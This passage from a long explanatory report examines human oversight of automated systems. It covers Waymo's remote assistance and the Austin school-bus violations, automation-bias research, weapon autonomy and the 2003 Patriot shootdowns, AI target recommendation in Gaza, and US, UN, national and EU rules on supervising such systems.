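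Waymo maintains that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. Koopman estimates that about 200 Waymo cars in Austin committed 24 violations, a rate of 12 percent, while about 1 percent of human drivers were caught. Comparing these rates is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road for far more hours than a private car and meets more buses. A fair comparison would count violations per bus encountered, but Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week.

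Investigators have since added to the case a 25 March incident in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

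CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* estimated that the investigation would take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, said it could take up to 24. An explanation of the worker's answer may not appear until 2027 or later. Software that recognizes buses better will not prevent a repeat if a worker's wrong answer can still override it.

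### Which bad advice can a car reject?

All seven companies that Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Nuro wrote that its software is designed to override risky input from remote assistants, and Aurora wrote that its trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation. The more specific promises are about suggested paths. Waymo says its software is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe" and that it checks this in every software release.

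A car can use its own sensors to check a path that a remote worker suggests. It can't as easily check the worker's answer to a factual question that those sensors couldn't resolve, so it is less likely to catch a mistake there.

| Worker's mistake | Can the car catch it? |
|---|---|
| Suggests a path through a parked truck | Usually, because its sensors detect the truck |
| Suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter | Yes, if it detects the cyclist and predicts the movement |
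| Says cones close the left lane when they close the right | Partly; it can avoid cones and people but may enter an empty closed lane |
| Says a bus's signals are off when they are on | Only if it weighs the answer against its own reading |
| Says it may pass an object that is really a person | Perhaps not, if the answer makes the software disregard the object |

A safe outcome is still possible in the fourth row. Suppose the software estimates a 90 percent chance that the signals are on, and workers get such questions wrong once in 50. The chance that the signals are on and the worker wrongly says "No" is 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.018. The chance that they are off and the worker rightly says "No" is 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.098. So after a "No", there is still about a 16 percent chance that the signals are on. That risk is far too high for driving past children, so the car should stay stopped. In Austin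 the car went ahead, and Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs a worker's answer against its own reading.

In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) replies "Apparently not for school buses" to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice. One case is enough to refute a promise that cars always reject bad advice, but it can't show how often they do. None of the companies said in their letters how many suggestions their cars had rejected.

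The letters also contain little about past mistakes. Markey had asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin case, called such details confidential. Two weeks after Waymo's letter, the NTSB published the worker's answer in that case.

### Wrong suggestions and missed problems

The Austin car sent a question without a suggested answer, so the case is not a clear example of automation bias. Motional and May Mobility often send their workers a plan to approve, which creates more opportunity for that bias.

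Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured both with 80 students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses.

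Students with the aid caught 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students with no aid caught 97 percent. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. They had the correct information in front of them in both situations.

Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent.

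Recent experiments give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more or less than 25 percent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the other 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

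The 7 percent and 65 percent figures differ partly because they are shares of different totals. The first is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, while the second is a share of only the wrong recommendations. The pathologists had also committed to a judgment before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway.

Results also depend on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on tasks that fit their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the machine's advice. This is a fair criticism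 of the laboratory evidence, but it can't explain the mammogram results, which came from radiologists.

The military study tested only errors of commission, as does any experiment that always gives its participants advice to judge. A robotaxi worker who is asked about some cones may never look at the pedestrian behind them, and the study provides no evidence on how often workers would notice hazards that the car hadn't flagged.

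### What shapes an answer

Approving a car's proposed plan often takes less effort than correcting it, since approval may take one click while a correction means studying the scene and drawing a new path. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favorable view of AI. Making a plan as easy to reject as to approve might therefore prevent some errors without any change to the car.

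A worker who is asked a narrow question also gets little of its context. Waymo's workers usually answer within seconds, which may be too little time to take in a whole traffic scene. In Austin, a worker who looked only at the final moment could have missed what had happened since the bus stopped. Rewinding the video could have shown it, but that takes time.

Employers measure that time. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its workers take to connect and resolve a request. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate at which experts abandoned correct judgments stayed at about 7 percent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The researchers had too little usable data for their planned statistical tests, so this is a pattern in the averages and may not hold elsewhere. Error size is meaningless for a yes-or-no question about a bus,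 but a larger error in a suggested path could mean entering a closed lane rather than clipping a cone.

An agent who has approved hundreds of good plans in a row may become more likely to miss a bad one. The nearest good evidence comes from the visual search experiments, in which people missed far more targets when targets were rare. The vigilance decrement adds to the problem on a long shift.

Routine approvals also make careless agents hard to identify. Suppose one proposed plan in 200 is unsafe. An agent who approves everything without looking is right 99.5 percent of the time. If a manager reviews 50 of that agent's sessions, there is only a 22 percent chance that the sample contains an unsafe plan. The agent would probably score very well on correctness and even higher on speed. Employers can measure judgment only by looking at how agents handle unsafe plans, which they may have to insert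 as tests.

Waymo immediately decertifies an agent after a mistake and requires retraining. This gives agents a strong reason to take care, which most of the online volunteers lacked. It may also discourage agents from admitting a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

### When a person and a machine do better together

A person helps most by supplying something the machine lacks. Waymo gives the example of a car on a blocked, narrow street. Its cars don't usually drive onto private driveways, but a remote worker guided this car onto one so that a truck could get by. The car could follow the guidance safely but would not ordinarily have considered the option.

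The gain from asking a person depends on which cases reach that person. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 school buses. The software is confident about 9,900 of them but wrong about 10 of those. It is unsure about the other 100. It would get 20 of these wrong by guessing, while a worker would get 2 wrong. The software alone would therefore make 30 errors, and referring the 100 unsure cases to a worker would cut the total to 12. Even a perfect worker could not cut it below 10, because the 10 confident errors would never be referred.

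Adding a person can also make results worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI advice led experts to correct 29 wrong judgments but to change 38 right ones to wrong, so on this measure they would have done slightly better without the advice. A more accurate system could easily reverse this result, since the number of right judgments lost depends on how often the advice is wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. It also did worse on decisions than on creative work.

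These findings are a reason not to send people every decision for approval. If a car judges gaps in traffic better than a remote worker, requiring the worker's approval adds delay and the chance of a wrong veto. But the car should refer a police officer's gestures to a person if people understand them better. Companies would have to compare the car's performance with people's on each type of question, and repeat the comparison as the software improves.

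### Remedies

A second reviewer helps less when the same thing can mislead both reviewers. If each is wrong once in 50 decisions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 2,500. But if half of the errors come from something that affects both, such as a frozen picture, both will be wrong at least once in 100. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested pairs in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), again in simulated flight. Two-person crews missed events that the automation did not announce, and followed its wrong directions, as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

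Those crews worked together, so one person could influence the other. A second robotaxi worker who answers without seeing the first answer might do better. This would double the work on each question, which would matter during a surge of requests. It makes the most sense for a few questions where a wrong answer could have severe consequences, such as whether a car may pass a school bus.

The Austin prompt could have been two neutral questions, one about the type of vehicle and one about its lights, each with "I can't tell" as a possible answer. A worker with a blocked view could then have chosen that answer instead of guessing. The prompt's ambiguity suggests this redesign, but nobody has shown that it would have changed the answer.

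Showing the car's uncertainty is harder to get right. A worker who knows the software is only 60 percent sure has a reason to look closely. But displaying "signals on, 90 percent" turns a neutral question into a suggestion, and the number is harmful if the software is often wrong when it reports 90 percent. Too many warnings about the software's faults could also lead people to reject good advice, and rejecting good advice was already the more common error in the military study.

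Asking for the person's answer first avoids some of this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people with designs that made them think before relying on an AI suggestion, for example by deciding for themselves before they saw it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with explanations of the AI's reasoning. They liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its interface by workers' preferences might choose a less effective one.

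Once the software and the person have answered separately, the car can wait if they disagree. In Austin, this rule would have kept the car behind the stop line if its software still assigned a high probability to the bus's signals being active. Koopman argues that nothing justifies moving before the bus closes its door and turns off its signals. But the fault that Waymo described in its recall arose from behavior meant to keep the car from obstructing other vehicles, and a car that waits too readily could hold up an ambulance. The rule needs an exception for emergencies and a quick way to reach a more senior worker.

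Other information can sometimes help resolve the disagreement. Koopman points out that the Austin school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016 and that school districts publish their stops and times. A bus's location can't show whether its lights are on, but a match with a scheduled stop would be a good reason to doubt a "No".

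## Can an operator stop a weapon that guides itself?

An operator can stop a weapon diving at its target only if the command arrives in time. The weapon cannot pause mid-dive, whereas a robotaxi can wait at a stop line while a remote worker disagrees with its software's decision.

How late the command can come depends on where the designers put the human decision. A remotely piloted aircraft, like the drones over Uruzgan and Kabul, fires when its crew tells it to. A loitering munition circles until its operator finds a target, then dives and explodes, and some models accept an abort command during the dive. Some newer attack drones fly the last stretch alone once an operator has picked the target. An air-defense system in automatic mode fires at whatever its software classifies as a threat unless somebody intervenes. Models differ, but in general terms they compare like this:

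| System | What the operator sees | Last moment to stop it | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft | Live video from the aircraft | Weapon release, or some seconds later if the crew can steer the missile away | The aircraft typically flies a preset route, and the crew can't fire |
| Loitering munition with an abort command | Live video from the munition | Shortly before impact | Depends on the design: it may break off, destroy itself or finish the attack |
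| Drone that completes its final approach alone | Live video until contact drops | Loss of contact, which may come soon after the operator picks the target | It carries on with the attack |
| Air-defense system in automatic mode | Symbols on a radar display | Launch, often less than a minute after the warning | The battery can keep firing with its own radar but loses other units' information |

An abort command is useful only if the operator sees the reason for it early enough. Suppose a munition dives at 150 km/h, the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator reacts in one second, and the command takes 0.3 seconds to return. The munition covers 67 meters in that time. If somebody steps out of a doorway when the munition is less than 67 meters away, the command will arrive too late. The minimum distance is actually longer, because the munition also needs room to turn away.

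The air-defense operator has a different problem, because a radar symbol, like the reconstructed scene on a robotaxi worker's screen, shows only the software's interpretation of the sensor data.

### Why jamming pushes autonomy into the last stretch

An attack drone's radio link is usually weakest near the target. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so if a drone is 10 kilometers from its operator and 500 meters from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger at the drone. The drone is also descending, and once a hill or a row of houses blocks the radio path, the operator loses the video as well as the control link.

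Designers in Ukraine have responded by having an onboard computer control the last stretch of the flight. The operator marks a target in the video while the link still works, and software follows the marked shape from frame to frame and steers toward it. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would use between one and two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. These are wartime estimates, not a controlled comparison, but even a much smaller gain would make commanders want the software.

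Drones can withstand jamming without autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which jammers can't affect. The operator keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. The spool adds weight and limits range, though, and the fiber can snag or break.

With onboard guidance, the operator makes their last informed decision when marking the target. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the final 500 meters in 18 seconds. In that time, a person can walk about 25 meters, which may bring them to the targeted vehicle. A soldier may surrender, or the software may lose track of the marked vehicle and switch to a similar one. A second drone filming from above may let its crew see these changes, but they can't call off the attack if the attacking drone no longer receives commands.

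Onboard guidance may also reduce the attention each attack gets. An operator who doesn't have to steer can launch another drone, which raises fan-out just as better software does for delivery robots. Before a US congressional commission in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems could recognize a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

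### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The Patriot is a ground-based system that launches missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that the Patriot's software had classified one plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

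The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types in use worldwide. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

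Other safeguards failed that night too. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had an undetected fault. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was working alone because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if this crew had waited.

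People chose to fire at the Tornado, so a human was in the loop. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, but it counted those rules among the causes. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The crew killed two allies while following its procedures, so the fault lies mostly with the procedures.

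The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had left the system in automatic mode. By his account, when they received an order to bring their launchers to readiness, the system fired at what it had classified as a ballistic missile, though nobody had decided to shoot.

The Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. It also engaged the two friendly aircraft. Two out of 11 engagements is consistent with the 18 percent friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

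Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have labeled about four aircraft as missiles, in addition to the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every missile label would then have been wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the software had classified 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly. The Defense Science Board similarly pointed out that with so many flights and batteries, even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody.

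The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which its crews were not facing. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills crews needed for situation awareness deteriorate. Bainbridge had warned of that kind of decline 20 years earlier.

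The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system, which was known from exercises to perform poorly. A corridor can protect a pilot even when the crew on the ground has no time to think. More operator control would have helped the Tornado's crew less if the operators still had only a minute to decide, a wrong label for the aircraft and no one to call. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in a CNAS (2017) report that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

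### Approving targets that a machine recommends

Software can also shape a strike before anyone launches a weapon, by suggesting whom or what to attack. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about two such systems. Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and The Gospel recommended buildings to attack. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and that the army knew that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male.

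The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to independently verify that each target met the legal definitions and the military's own rules.

The two accounts don't fully contradict each other, since an army can require independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. The interviews were anonymous, and the military has not published records showing how long reviewers took or how often they said no. If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 names would have been wrong.

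Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian report, cautions against confusing systems that support target selection with autonomous weapons, because these systems do not carry out attacks. That is correct, but a target list that people approve without checking can have much the same effect as a weapon that selects its own targets, and it can affect far more people than one drone.

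Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". No experiment has established a minimum review time for targets, and a fixed number would be a poor rule because the time should depend on what the reviewer has to check. A reviewer might have to check the person's identity, how recent the location is, what the person is doing now, who else is nearby and any evidence against the recommendation. If each check takes two minutes, one review takes ten minutes, and 100 recommendations a day take nearly 17 hours. A unit with one reviewer per shift would have to limit how many recommendations the software makes, or the reviewers would rush.

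Giving reviewers more time is not enough, as the eight hours of observation in Kabul showed. They also need to see the evidence behind the score, including some from a source the software didn't use, and should record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation. Automation-bias experiments support recording a judgment first, though none tested it on military targets. Refusing a strike has to be as easy as approving one, and no strike should go ahead if nobody answers.

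Commanders could test reviewers by inserting errors for them to catch, as employers can with robotaxi agents. A low rejection rate alone may mean either that the reviewers are careless or that the software is accurate.

Someone must also be able to reconstruct the decision afterward. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that the degree of autonomy matters less than how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the US military has little ability to tell whether AI contributed to wrongly targeting civilians. A Pentagon inspector general had found in May that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and stopped funding a platform for data on it.

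### What the US directive requires

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09. Its current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack.

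The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. It is "operator-supervised" if operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Just Security describes the operator as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones.

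These definitions put most final-approach drones in the semi-autonomous category. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone locked onto one tank is therefore semi-autonomous even if it flies the last 500 meters without contact with its operator, while a drone sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous. The classification does not depend on whether the operator can stop the drone.

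Another clause requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it has to break off. How much protection this gives depends on how tightly the commander set the limits.

New autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need. The requirement doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided those systems engage objects and not people. The second exemption makes sense for missile defense, where waiting for approval could be fatal, but it relies on the software to recognize objects correctly. In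 2003, the Patriot's software labeled two crewed aircraft as missiles.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the directive does not require that. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also disclosed a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop rather than in it.

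On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but two weeks later Military Times was still citing the 2023 rule, which appears to remain the latest public version. The memorandum also calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, this definition excludes a drone that has lost its link in the final approach.

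Researchers disagree about how much the update should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as one weapon system, which would cover software like Lavender. Just Security argues that tighter definitions would be enough. The CSIS proposal fits the evidence from Gaza better, but it might require a weapons review for almost any military database.

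A written standard also needs people to carry it out. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that teaches the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

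### "Meaningful human control" and the UN talks

Many governments and campaigners want a different standard, "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that a person understands how the weapon will behave, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, limits where and for how long the weapon can operate, and can intervene.

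A weapon can meet a requirement for human judgment without clearly meeting one for human control. An operator who marks a tank has exercised judgment, which may be all the American standard requires. It is harder to say whether the operator has control during the next 18 seconds. A strict reading of "control" would require a working link, though a looser one would accept tight limits on time and area, since these also restrict what the drone can do.

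Governments have been mixing the terms for years. According to *The Cove*, an Australian Army website, one British document calls for "appropriate human oversight", while another describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". *The Cove* lists both alongside NATO's formula of judgment and care. At the UN talks in early 2026, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, one delegation wanted to prohibit weapons that allow for neither meaningful human control nor the combination of judgment and control described in a compromise wording.

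Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are arriving faster than the rules to govern them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and weaker accountability. The groups want to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest before armies depend on them.

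The US government has long argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that, in this view, judgment requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The June memorandum adds that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The new targeting doctrine says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Verification is also difficult because the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting that inspectors can't see.

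The argument from speed is convincing for defense against missiles, which can arrive in less than a minute. It is much weaker for target lists when an army has hours or days to investigate the people on them. A treaty should treat these cases differently, and the proposal to prohibit some weapons and regulate others would allow that.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group agreed on 4 September 2026 on a final report with draft elements for a possible agreement. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva open negotiations on binding rules.

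The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November and did not open negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, even though its forces have strong reasons to want drones that can finish an attack alone.

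Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 156 states backed a resolution in 2025 calling for work toward future negotiations. Such a treaty could set a standard sooner, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

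## What does the law require, and who is held responsible?

The treaty talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rules, but several governments regulate the people who supervise driverless cars. The rules in Germany, Britain, California and China differ on who may do the job and how many supervisors a company needs, but none limits how often a supervisor may be wrong.

| Place | Rule and status | Who may supervise | Staffing and response | Connection and records |
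|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Act in force since July 2021, ordinance since July 2022 | A "technical supervisor" with a technical qualification, training and a driving license | No fixed ratio; must act without delay | Car must reach a minimal risk condition if the link fails; its keeper stores data on each intervention |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024; full system planned for late 2027 | A licensed company | Mostly left to regulations | Mostly left to regulations |
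| California | Rules adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in | Trained, licensed assistants; remote drivers also need a state permit | No fixed ratio; emergency officials must get an answer within 30 seconds | Company reports its average and maximum latency and keeps training records |
| China | National trial guide, published December 2023 | Trained remote safety officers, if the city agrees | At least one for every three driverless taxis | Car stores at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash |

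In Germany, a technical supervisor approves maneuvers that a car proposes and can switch the car off, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. The 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. This training may help a supervisor diagnose a faulty sensor, but there is no obvious reason why it would make them better at seeing whether a school bus's lights are flashing.

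The German rule on records is more useful. The car's keeper must store the connection's delay and bandwidth, among other data. After an error like the one in Austin, investigators could check whether the worker had been looking at delayed video. A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on a five-year trial since December 2025.

Britain's act will make a licensed company responsible for journeys without a driver. The government planned to issue permits for driverless-taxi pilots from spring 2026, before the full system takes effect. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to ban remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country.

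Under China's ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February 2026 instead of about 70. That many people would shorten the queue for help in a blackout. But the ratio doesn't depend on how often cars need help, so a company whose cars rarely need it must hire as many people as one with an equally large fleet that needs it constantly.

### Driver or assistant?

California's requirements depend on whether a worker counts as a remote driver or a remote assistant. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a remote driver must have held a license for three years without causing a crash that hurt anyone, and have no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. An assistant needs only a valid license and training for each type of request. Both must be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article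 3.8 Regulations* extends these requirements to commercial services.

A company must also explain how it sets the number of assistants on duty and how it tested its operations against its reported latency. The state sets no limit for the number of assistants or for latency.

The rules on working hours also have a gap. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. The DMV also told the committee that a foreign license counts as valid, so the work can be done from abroad.

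### The Markey investigation

Foreign licenses had become a national issue two months earlier. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) sent 14 questions to each of seven companies. Markey wrote that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States, and that no federal or state law explicitly required them to be sober on duty. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's agents worked in the Philippines.

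The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff, who made up half of its remote workforce. Waymo required them to hold a local license, not an American one. The only other exception was at Motional, where a few workers could not get a license because of a physical disability.

Waymo replied that its agents are licensed drivers and that it checks their criminal and driving records, tests them for drugs, and trains them in American road rules. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the specialized team that handles collisions and police contact is based in the United States.

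Having once passed a driving test doesn't show that a license holder can read a scene from a video feed in a few seconds. Markey's office asked whether the worker in the Austin school bus case had an American license, but that worker was in Michigan, so the use of an overseas call center can't explain the error. The better argument for keeping the work in the United States is that American investigators can question the workers and demand the records.

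Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices, and his office promised a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. In May, a House committee added rules for driverless trucks to a large transportation bill. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports that the rules would require any remote backup to be in the United States. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes a proposal under which the manufacturer would take on the duties of a human driver while the software is driving, and the transportation secretary could set requirements for remote staff.

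California went further and passed a law, SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an early draft that required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold California licenses. The draft also required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, the same ratio as China's. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ratio was unrelated to how often cars request help.

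The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), drops the ratio and applies the location rule only to remote drivers, starting 1 July 2028. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore keep working if the state classifies them as assistants. But the legislature finds in the same law that public safety requires people "providing remote input" to be in the United States, and that description seems to include these agents.

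Other parts of the law address the San Francisco blackout more directly. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once, and they must send technicians immediately to cars that block traffic. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. But each company estimates its own maximum number of sessions, and before December 2025 Waymo might not have planned for a third of the city losing power.

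### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight in many fields besides transport. Article 14 requires designers of "high-risk" AI systems to make them suitable for effective human oversight while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
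- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it so that it comes to a safe stop

Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

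High-risk uses include hiring, exam grading, border control and road traffic management. The category also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. But the act leaves cars and civil drones to their own safety laws. The European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws, but the article doesn't directly bind a robotaxi company.

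The act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in spring 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply.

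### A duty to supervise is not a test of supervision

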